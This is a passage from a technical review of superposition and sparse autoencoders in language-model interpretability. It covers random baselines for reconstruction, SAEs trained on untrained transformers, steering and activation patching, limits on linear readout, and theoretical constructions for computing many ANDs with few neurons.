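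Templeton and colleagues called their training objective only a proxy for their goal, interpretability. In the version of the paper posted in May 2026, they write that they lack rigorous ways to check whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Why some success is guaranteed

The dictionary mentioned earlier, with one entry for every activation vector, can rebuild any set of vectors, so its success shows nothing about them. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by using far fewer directions than words, so many words had to share each direction. But a small dictionary of just the coordinate axes and their opposites can also rebuild every vector perfectly if enough latents are active. Explained variance therefore means little without the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents.

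Between these extremes, even random directions can recover a fair share of a vector. For a vector x of length 1 in m dimensions and a dictionary of n random directions, the overlaps with x follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√m. We can approximate x by keeping the k directions with the largest overlaps, multiplying each by its overlap, and adding them up. If s is the sum of the k squared overlaps, the result has a part of length s along x and a part at right angles to x, made up of k unrelated pieces whose squared lengths add up to about s. Rescaled to fit x as well as possible, it recovers a share s²/(s² + s) = s/(1 + s) of the squared length of x.

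The table gives the results for 2,304 dimensions, which is the width of the residual stream in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 directions for this model.

| Dictionary | Active latents | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 73,728 random directions | 1 | under 1% |
| 73,728 random directions | 160 | 41% |
| 73,728 random directions | 320 | 55% |
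| 737,280 random directions | 160 | 50% |
| One direction for every vector in the data | 1 | 100% |

The shares for random directions are the same whatever x is, so an SAE's accuracy is evidence of structure only if it exceeds them. The first row also shows why researchers should test a dictionary on new vectors. If the vectors had no structure, a dictionary that had memorized 73,728 of them would recover less than 1% of the next one. We can't calculate the corresponding figure for Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic hasn't published the model's size.

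### Rebuilding without finding the true features

A dictionary that rebuilds vectors well may still have the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The BatchTopK SAE found three of the 3,200 features, while the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The researchers attribute the TopK SAE's success to its strict limit on every input, which they say leaves less room for alternative solutions.

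They say people would normally consider 67% reasonably strong. But at these sizes, the calculation above gives roughly 60% for random directions, so the three SAEs did little better than chance. Their failure is a good reason to compare explained variance with a random baseline, but it doesn't show that an SAE can far exceed that baseline while missing nearly every feature.

In a second version of the data, some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE found 43% of the features and the others found only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features accounted for more than half of all activations, so an SAE could miss nearly all the rest and still rebuild the vectors fairly well.

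Something similar happened with Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion latents in use. They also pointed out that the rebuilt vector can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

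### Directions that barely learn

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. The first kept its random dictionary directions fixed while the encoder learned as usual. The second let the directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third kept the encoder's weights random, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the dictionary. The researchers reasoned that ordinary SAEs should score much higher than these if the usual scores measure real features.

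They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Besides explained variance and interpretability, they measured how well a simple classifier could detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from one or five latents. They also tested whether changing latents could alter one fact about a city without altering others. The table shows the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma.

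| SAE | Explained variance | Detection, one latent | Detection, five latents | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions, matched to the spread of the data | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random directions, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
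| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The handicapped SAEs match fully trained ones on some scores, but no single handicapped SAE matches them on every score. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the two kinds match, but their main comparison uses the best handicapped SAE for each score separately. Across all three layers, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at detection from one latent in 21 of 30 and at fact editing in 20 of 30.

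The results for explained variance support the reconstruction claim. With fixed uniform directions, the SAEs explained 40–46% of the variance on the two Gemma layers and 27–29% on Llama. The calculation above predicts 41% and 30%, so these SAEs did about as well as random directions would on any vectors. Fully trained SAEs explained 80–89%. On layer 12, matching the random directions to the spread of the data closed only about a third of the gap.

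The directions kept near their starting points did much better than the fixed ones, explaining 79% of the variance on layer 12. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such directions will almost certainly miss any given feature, because the chance that the feature lies within reach of even one of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But that calculation counts only exact matches. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions in this space. These SAEs could therefore learn a great deal, so their success doesn't show that nearly random directions are good enough.

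Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the SAE with restricted directions and 0.90 for the fully trained one. This isn't surprising, because the score depends on which texts activate a latent. The encoder determines that, and it was trained in both cases. The random encoder is a harder test. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, though that is still far from zero given that their encoder weights were never trained.

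The detection scores are harder to defend, because with five latents the gap between fully trained SAEs and the best handicapped ones was only 3–8%. The researchers attribute this small gap to chance, since some latents in a dictionary of tens of thousands will happen to match almost any concept.

The editing scores mean little outside Gemma's layer 12. Each score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

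Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs with restricted directions do well because SAEs mainly learn to select from a rich supply of random directions. They don't claim to have confirmed this mechanism, but in one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had hardly moved, compared with 0.86 at the end. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

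### Networks that never learned anything

An SAE can also learn well from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and a third used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a token never had the same vector twice.

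In the larger models, interpretability scores were very similar for the trained and random versions, and close to chance for the control. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random models and often far lower for the control.

Heap and colleagues found that latents in trained and random models differed in how widely their activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, and many latents responded to just one or a few tokens. One responded to "Stark", whether the text was about Tony Stark or the city of Starkville. Only the trained models had many latents that responded to a wide range of tokens and were still easy to describe.

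The one-entry-per-vector argument probably explains much of this. A random transformer still gives every token a fixed starting vector. Pythia's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs for the largest model had about 262,000 latents, enough for several per token. A latent that detects a single token is easy to describe and useful for rebuilding vectors, and it can exist even if the network has learned nothing.

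Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Like Heap and colleagues, they found many latents for single tokens, along with others they couldn't make sense of. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. Heap and colleagues also found that, in larger models, an average interpretability score can fail to show the difference between a trained network and a random one.

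One of two proposed explanations for the good scores of random networks is that the input data are already in superposition and the network preserves it. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zero feature values. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is (WD)z. The directions are now the columns of WD, but the feature values are the same. This is exact for matrix multiplication, and a small example suggested that something similar can happen in a network with ReLUs.

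The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors or random noise through a small random network, SAEs could rebuild the outputs more efficiently than the inputs. They found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that training produced the superposition. Language may be a special case, because most words and concepts are rare. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare.

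### A version that could fail

For Gemma, a testable version of the reconstruction claim might be that a dictionary of 73,728 directions, with an average of 160 active at a time, explains at least 80% of the variance of new activation vectors. It should also do clearly better than a random dictionary of the same size, matched to the spread of the data, and an SAE trained on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activation vectors. The Gaussian baseline matters because vectors that vary mainly along a few directions are easy to rebuild even if they contain no sparse features.

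Heap and colleagues made this second kind of comparison for ordinary word vectors. SAEs rebuilt real word vectors more efficiently than matched noise, but the gap was smaller than it was for artificial data built from sparse features. If the gap disappeared for a language model's activation vectors, good reconstruction would no longer be evidence for sparse features.

The claim also requires the directions to be nearly orthogonal, and existing dictionaries do worst on this requirement. Lee and colleagues measure a dictionary by the largest overlap between any two of its directions. They derive that n directions should fit into m dimensions with no overlap above √(20 ln n / m), which is about 0.31 for the Gemma dictionary. They found that published SAEs often exceed their limits. This test is harsh, because a single pair of near-duplicates can fail it and related features may overlap for good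 reason. A fairer test would require, say, 99% of pairs to overlap by less than 0.1.

The Gemma dictionary explains 85% of the variance, compared with 57% for the matched random one. A transformer with random weights might also show a wide gap. That wouldn't count against the reconstruction claim, which doesn't require the network to have learned its directions or to use them.

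## Does the network itself read these directions?

The network certainly reads some of these directions. A language model's output layer reads tens of thousands of token directions from a space with far fewer dimensions. In the middle layers, researchers have often changed a model's behavior by changing a single latent, but they have less often shown that the model's own weights read that latent on ordinary inputs. The evidence for whole dictionaries is mixed. Later layers respond to activation vectors rebuilt from a dictionary much as they do to the real ones, but the part that the dictionary leaves out also affects the output.

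### Decodable, steerable and read

A property is decodable if someone can work it out from the activation vector. A direction is steerable if changing the value along it changes the network's behavior. The network reads a direction if its own weights pick up the value along it on ordinary inputs and its output depends on that value. The readout claim is about reading, but most experiments test decoding or steering.

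Suppose an activation vector has three entries. The first is +1 for French text and −1 for English text, but every later weight on it is zero because the network identifies the language in another way. The second is +1 for formal text and −1 for informal text, and later layers use it to choose words. The third is 0 on every ordinary input, but if it rose to 1, a later neuron would make the network write French.

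A probe on the first entry would detect French perfectly, but changing that entry would do nothing. Changing the third entry would switch the language, but on ordinary inputs that entry holds no information and the network never uses it. Only the second entry would let a probe detect French, switch the language when changed, and be used by the network on ordinary inputs.

Decoding is the easiest of the three to achieve, and even layers with random weights make many functions of their inputs decodable. SAE latents aren't especially good for decoding. In a 2025 study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on latents with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, applied directly to the activation vectors. The latents did worse on average in all four settings tested, which were scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data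 unlike the training data, though they did better on some individual datasets.

This result is weak evidence against the readout claim for SAE dictionaries. A neuron, like a logistic regression, can read along any direction. If the best direction for detecting a property isn't a latent's direction, there is no obvious reason why training would make the network read along the latent's direction instead.

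### The output layer

A language model's last step multiplies the final activation vector h by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Token i's score is the dot product wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is its row, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers therefore know which directions this step reads and which token each one scores. In the smallest GPT-2, the step reads about 50,000 token directions from 768 dimensions.

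In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether interference between such directions could explain why larger models have lower loss, that is, predict text better. They began with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features were more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, and sometimes reversed it to push every feature's direction towards length one.

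With little superposition, the toy network stored about as many features as it had dimensions, and its loss depended on how common the features it left out were. With strong superposition, it stored every feature, and for a wide range of feature frequencies the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. This happens because the squared overlaps between many directions spread out in m dimensions average about 1/m, and interference adds to the squared error in proportion to the squared overlap.

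Liu and colleagues then examined the output layers of four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's row had a length above zero, so the models had not dropped rare tokens as toy networks drop unimportant features. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them. When they fitted the models' losses, the part related to model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's predicted exponent of 1.

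For tokens, the lengths of the output layer's rows are enough to establish that the network reads these directions. If 50,000 nonzero directions share 768 dimensions, many must overlap, and the output layer reads all of them at every step. The overlaps are weaker evidence that the network learned anything, because random directions in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m.

A 1/m trend also doesn't mean that the overlaps are as small as random ones. In the smallest GPT-2, which uses the same vectors for its input and output, Luisto's average overlap of 0.27 implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.07, more than 50 times the 1/768 expected for random directions. Much of this overlap may be harmless. If all token directions share a common part, that part raises every token's score by the same amount, which doesn't change the output of softmax.

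The match in exponents is suggestive, but larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues had to assume that the losses due to width and depth shrink at similar rates. Their toy model also leaves out the transformer's layers and takes its list of features from the vocabulary, which the model's designers chose. In a middle layer, researchers know the weights that read the residual stream, but not which features those weights read.

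The Jacobian lens, which Shi and colleagues review, is one way to extend the idea to the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026. For each token and layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation vector would affect the model's chance of producing that token now or later, and averaged the result over many texts. This gives one direction per token in each layer, so the directions again outnumber the dimensions.

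Gurnee and colleagues then took activation vectors for particular concepts and split each into a sparse sum of these token directions and a remainder. With 16 token directions per concept, the sparse part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. In a task where the model had to name a member of a category, swapping one concept's sparse part for another's put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The researchers picked these directions for their estimated effect on the output, so the sparse part should have had some advantage. Still, an advantage this large from so little of the variance shows that variance is a poor guide to what the network reads.

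### Steering with latents

Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Holding a latent that responds to errors in code at three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Holding the same latent at minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output that a buggy program would have had without the bug. When they held a latent for addition at five times its maximum, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

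The researchers inferred what these latents represent from the inputs that activate them, and steering had effects that matched. This would be surprising if the directions had nothing to do with the model's computation. But steering set the latents to values far outside their normal range, often in contexts where they would have been inactive. A model could respond to such extreme values through weights that otherwise have little effect.

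Some evidence for the addition latent also comes from ordinary operation. When the model ran code containing an addition function, this latent was among the ten with the largest contributions to the output, as estimated using its natural value.

Shi and colleagues discuss another case, from a November 2025 Anthropic update, that starts from a behavior the model already shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Steering a single refusal latent in the negative direction raised it to 93%. The researchers did not test widely for side effects, but the result is good evidence that this latent affected accuracy on these questions.

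Selected successes don't show how well a typical latent works. In 2025 Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and combined the three scores. Shi and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
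| A small trained change to the activation vectors | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 |

The difference in means is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. This direction beat the SAE latent on 58.7% of the concepts, a narrower win than the average scores suggest.

Part of the problem was the choice of latent. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic descriptions to match latents to concepts. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labeled examples to help choose latents, SAE steering scored close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference but still below prompting. Poor steering scores are therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't read its latents, but they do show that a latent's description doesn't reliably predict what changing the latent will do.

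### Running the network on rebuilt vectors

Steering tests one latent at a time. To test a whole dictionary, researchers replace the activation vector at one layer with the SAE's rebuilt version and let the rest of the network run. They usually report the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_rebuilt) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_rebuilt is its loss with rebuilt vectors, and L_removed is its loss when the vector at that layer is removed. The score depends heavily on how the researchers remove the vector. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the loss with rebuilt vectors is 3.2. If setting the vector to zero gives a loss of 10, the dictionary recovers 97%. If replacing it with the average vector gives a loss of 5, the same dictionary recovers 90%. Studies have used both methods, and scores from different methods aren't comparable.

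A high score means that the rebuilt vector keeps most of what later layers use, but those layers may not read the individual latents. In the earlier example of colored shapes, the nine-entry dictionary would recover 100% of the loss, although the network reads color and shape separately.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a finer test. The researchers moved an activation vector step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's output began to change sharply. The results were almost identical whether the target was another real activation vector or the SAE's reconstruction of it, except that the sharp change came slightly later for reconstructions. Later layers therefore seem to process a reconstructed vector much like a real one, with a little information missing.

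If the part of an activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild were only noise, the network should be less sensitive to it than to other changes of the same size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) tested this by moving activation vectors different distances along the SAE's error, the real vector minus the rebuilt one, and measuring how far the model's output probabilities shifted. Small moves had little effect, but beyond a certain distance the shift grew steadily. For ordinary SAEs, the network was about as sensitive to the error direction as to random directions matched to the spread of real activation vectors.

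The same researchers tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output. For these, moving along the error direction had little effect up to a distance of about 50, after which the effect grew rapidly. This makes sense because such an SAE can omit a large part of the vector if the output hardly depends on it.

Ordinary SAEs can make the opposite mistake and use many latents for something that doesn't affect the network's output. In a 2024 example from Braun and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the direction with the highest variance at one place in a model had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end SAE had two. The readout claim is false for those 593 latents beyond the first position, even though they improve the reconstruction.

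Other work confirms that the part SAEs miss matters. Marks and colleagues (2025) traced how a small Pythia model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 100 latents explained most of its behavior on this task. But when they removed the SAE errors from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. Engels and colleagues split SAE errors into a part that a linear map could predict from the activation vector and the rest. Adding either part to the activations raised the model's loss in proportion to the part's length.

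These results count against the view that a network reads a sparse set of directions and that everything else is noise. They don't refute the readout claim outright, because reconstruction at a single layer preserves most of what the network uses.

### Pathways the network does not normally use

Many causal experiments use activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of an activation vector with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes. Unlike steering at ten times the maximum, patching uses only values that occur naturally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can still give misleading results.

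In the three-entry example, the first entry records the language but affects nothing, and the third is always 0 but would make the network write French if it rose to 1. The direction halfway between these two entries, (1, 0, 1)/√2, detects French perfectly, because French texts have a value of 0.71 along it and English texts have −0.71. Setting this value to 0.71 while the network runs on an English text adds 1 to the first and third entries. The first goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect, and the third goes from 0 to 1, which makes the network write French.

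The direction is therefore decodable and steerable, and the patch set it to a value it takes on ordinary French texts. But the network never reads the language from this vector. The patch worked because it raised the third entry to a value that no ordinary input produces.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as desired, and found an effective direction in a nonlinear layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. Such cases are possible because a nonlinear layer has more neurons than the stream it writes to has dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2, the layer has 3,072 neurons and the stream has 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304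 dimensions of the layer have no effect on anything later.

A direction in the residual stream also carries the same information, and further experiments confirmed its role in the model's computation. Patching can therefore find directions that the network reads, but its results need support from evidence about the mechanism.

Wu and colleagues dispute this account, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge an equivalent description in which nothing is dormant. On that description, the network in the example reads both (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (1, 0, −1)/√2. Both directions carry the language and affect the output, but their effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible, because nearly every nonlinear layer between two parts of a network that exchange a feature would then contain such a pair. Their view seems right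 for explaining the network, since two effects that always cancel contribute nothing to its behavior.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turned the cancellation into a general test. They proved that the effects of patching a vector's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole vector. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector moves the output in the opposite direction.

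Trained directions often change a network's output more than replacing the entire vector does. In a small Qwen model that judges movie reviews, a direction trained by distributed alignment search, at the last step before the output, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire vector. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, rather than to make the effect large, removed most of the excess. Inside the networks, trained directions even had effects at places where replacing the whole vector had no significant effect.

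SAE training doesn't reward large effects on the output, so it has no built-in bias toward such directions. But researchers introduce a similar bias when they pick latents and steering strengths for their striking results. Comparing a latent's effect with the effect of patching the whole vector would help, but this isn't possible when the latent is set to ten times its maximum, because no ordinary input produces the resulting vector.

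In 2025 Makelov and colleagues returned to the task with Mary and John and tested whether changing a few SAE latents could reproduce the effect of patching in a vector from a different prompt. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. This suggests that learned directions match something the model depends on, although in the fact-editing test of Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with restricted directions did as well as trained ones.

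### How much can one linear map read?

Every neuron and attention head starts by applying a linear map to its input. This limits how many features a network can read in one step, however many it stores. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same. Features are linearly represented if the activation vector is a sum of scaled feature directions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes. They are linearly accessible if, for each feature, some weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the feature's value to within a small error.

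A network can store a feature along one direction and read it along another. Suppose it stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Reading "cat" along its own storage direction would pick up 0.6 of "happy". But the weights (1, −0.75) give exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the weights (0, 1.25) do the reverse. Reading a feature without interference requires its readout direction to be at right angles to the other features' storage directions. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's storage and readout directions can even be almost at right angles to each other.

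This affects how to test the readout claim. An SAE's decoder holds the storage directions, and its encoder holds the readout directions. Adding (1, 0) steers "cat" alone, while adding (1, −0.75) would also lower the reading for "happy" by 0.94. To see whether a neuron reads "cat", one should compare its weights with the readout direction, (1, −0.75). A neuron whose weights don't match a latent's decoder direction may therefore still be reading that latent.

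With two features in two dimensions, the readout can be exact. With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Suppose there are d features, at most k of them are active at once, and their values lie between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions m a layer needs if one fixed linear map must read every feature with an error below ε, for every possible combination of active features. Leaving out constant factors, the answers are:

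| Method of reading | Width that is enough | Width that is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log d / ε² | (k² / log k) log(d/k), for a fixed ε |
| Sparse optimization | k log(d/k) | – |

The first formula comes from limiting the overlap between directions. If all overlaps are below ε/k, k active features together shift a reading by less than ε, even if their effects all have the same sign. Random directions have overlaps that small once the width reaches about (k/ε)² log d.

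The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout directions may differ from the storage directions. Garg and colleagues show that if the layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interfere by more than ε/k. So at least 2k other features must each interfere with some feature by more than ε/k. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates those k produces an error above ε.

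Sparse optimization avoids the square by searching for the feature values with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation vector. It fits all the features together, whereas a linear map reads each one without regard to which others are active.

Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't remove the limit. If a neuron is on exactly when a feature is present, its weighted sum must be above some threshold in exactly those cases, so a linear map could already separate them from the rest. Garg and colleagues prove a nearly quadratic bound for this separation task as well.

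The guarantee is very weak at realistic sizes. For a dictionary of 73,728 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the random construction guarantees errors below 0.5 only when three or fewer features are active. Even with the best possible spacing, the largest overlap would be at least 0.02, so this argument could never cover more than 24 active features. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained had 160 active latents.

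But a network doesn't have to handle every combination, only the ones that usually occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for a given set of active features, a width proportional to k log d is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. The interference then partly cancels instead of adding up. With random directions and active features of value 1, it is typically about √(k/m). From this one can estimate how many absent features would give a reading above 0.5 in the Gemma example:

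| Active features | Typical interference | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | almost always none |
| 40 | 0.13 | about 5 |
| 80 | 0.19 | about 270 |
| 160 | 0.26 | about 2,100 |

A linear map could read the whole dictionary almost perfectly with 20 active features, but with 160 equally strong ones, false alarms would outnumber real features by about 13 to 1. Actual latents vary in strength and their directions aren't random, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They suggest a network can read its strongest features cleanly in one step, but probably not everything an SAE lists as active.

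This limit may affect what networks learn to store. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that toy networks store all their features only above a critical width, which grows with the number of active features. The paper's formula for this width matches the minimum width at which a single thresholding step can decode the features. The toy network's decoder is a single step of this kind, so the network gains little from storing features that the step can't decode. A transformer could refine its readings over several layers. Vompa found that an SAE that repeatedly refines its estimate can recover features that a linear readout can't, but nobody has shown that language models do something similar.

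A network may not need to read every feature separately. A layer with 3,072 neurons computes only 3,072 weighted sums of its input, far fewer than the number of directions in a large dictionary. Garg and colleagues conclude that each layer probably does more than extract individual features. If so, many neurons combine several stored features into something new, and a reading too noisy to identify one feature may still be useful in that combination.

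## Can a network compute more features than it has neurons?

In theory, a layer can compute far more new features than it has neurons if few inputs are active at once. Small networks have learned to do this, but only on some tasks and with some loss functions. Nobody has yet shown that a language model does it.

### Why storage isn't enough

The pentagon network only stored and recovered features it was given. To compute a new feature, a layer has to produce one that no direction in its input already represents. The standard test case is AND. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then "x AND y" is 1 only when both are 1. A neuron can compute this as ReLU(x + y − 1), but no weighted sum of x and y equals it for all inputs.

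Combinations quickly outnumber features. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so a layer with a separate neuron for every pair would need that many neurons. According to the computation claim, real layers compute more new features than they have neurons by sharing neurons among features.

Elhage and colleagues ran one small experiment on computation, which Shi and colleagues review. The network had to output the absolute value of each feature. Computing each absolute value separately takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse, the trained network used fewer neurons by sharing them among features. Where one feature wrongly raised another feature's output, a different neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

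### Every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias (a fixed offset) of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two inputs in its subset are active. Its output doesn't show which ones are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, you average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs.

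Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with a probability of 10%. Any two inputs then have about 100 neurons in common. If those two are active and nothing else is, all 100 neurons output 1, and so the reading is 1. If only one of them is active, along with some third input, about 10 of the 100 neurons also connect to the third input. Those ten output 1, which gives a reading of 0.1 instead of 0. The errors grow with the number of active inputs, as these average readings show:

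| Active inputs in total | Both members of the pair active | One member active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Individual readings typically differ from these averages by less than 0.1, so a cut-off at 0.9 would separate true pairs from false ones in every row. The cut-off would fail with ten active inputs, because pairs with one active member would give an average reading of 0.9. When few enough inputs are active, 10,000 neurons compute about half a million ANDs, and each neuron contributes to nearly 5,000 of them.

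Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active inputs, the width needed grows very slowly with the number of inputs m. Leaving out constant factors, log⁸ m / ε² neurons are enough to keep every error below ε. But the eighth power makes this guarantee nearly useless at ordinary sizes. For 1,000 inputs, log⁸ m is about 97 million if the logarithm is in base 2, while one neuron per pair would take only 499,500. For a million inputs, it is about 25 billion, as Shi and colleagues calculate, against 500 billion pairs. The example above shows that the design can do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem is little help in predicting what a layer with a few thousand neurons can do.

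In a transformer, the inputs to a layer may themselves be in superposition, so each neuron also picks up interference from features outside its subset. Hänni and colleagues show that a width proportional to √m / ε² is then enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. When several such layers are stacked, the errors of each layer carry into the next, so their construction alternates the computing layers with error-correction layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. A deep network built this way needs a width of roughly m^(2/3) to imitate a logic circuit with m features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of active features. For a million features, that would be 10,000 neurons per layer.

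### A limit for whole families of tasks

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a much lower limit on how many features a network can compute. For the tasks they studied, a network with n neurons can compute at most about n² / log n features.

Adler and Shavit derive the limit by counting bits. In a fixed network design, the weights have to specify which million ANDs the network computes and in what order it outputs them. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that comes to 2.3 million weights, or one square matrix for a layer about 1,500 neurons wide. Adler and Shavit show that the limit remains even if the network can be wrong on a fixed share of the relevant inputs,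 as long as that share is less than half.

This limit applies to designs that must be able to compute any list in a family. A network built for one particular list can be smaller. The list of all pairs takes no bits to specify, since there is only one such list, and the network Hänni and colleagues designed for it needs fewer neurons than the limit would require if it applied. The limit may still be more relevant to much of what language models know. Which surname belongs with which first name is largely arbitrary, so a network that memorizes such pairs has to store the list in its weights.

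Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to their own limit. For inputs that appear in only a few ANDs, each AND gets its own random group of neurons, and both of its inputs connect to that whole group. In the earlier design, each input has its own group, and a pair is read from the overlap between two groups. Adler and Shavit's networks make no errors when at most two inputs are active. Handling up to ten active inputs multiplies the width by about 10,000, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

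### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

People chose the weights in all these designs, which leaves open whether training finds similar weights. One small experiment seemed to answer that question, but researchers have debated it.

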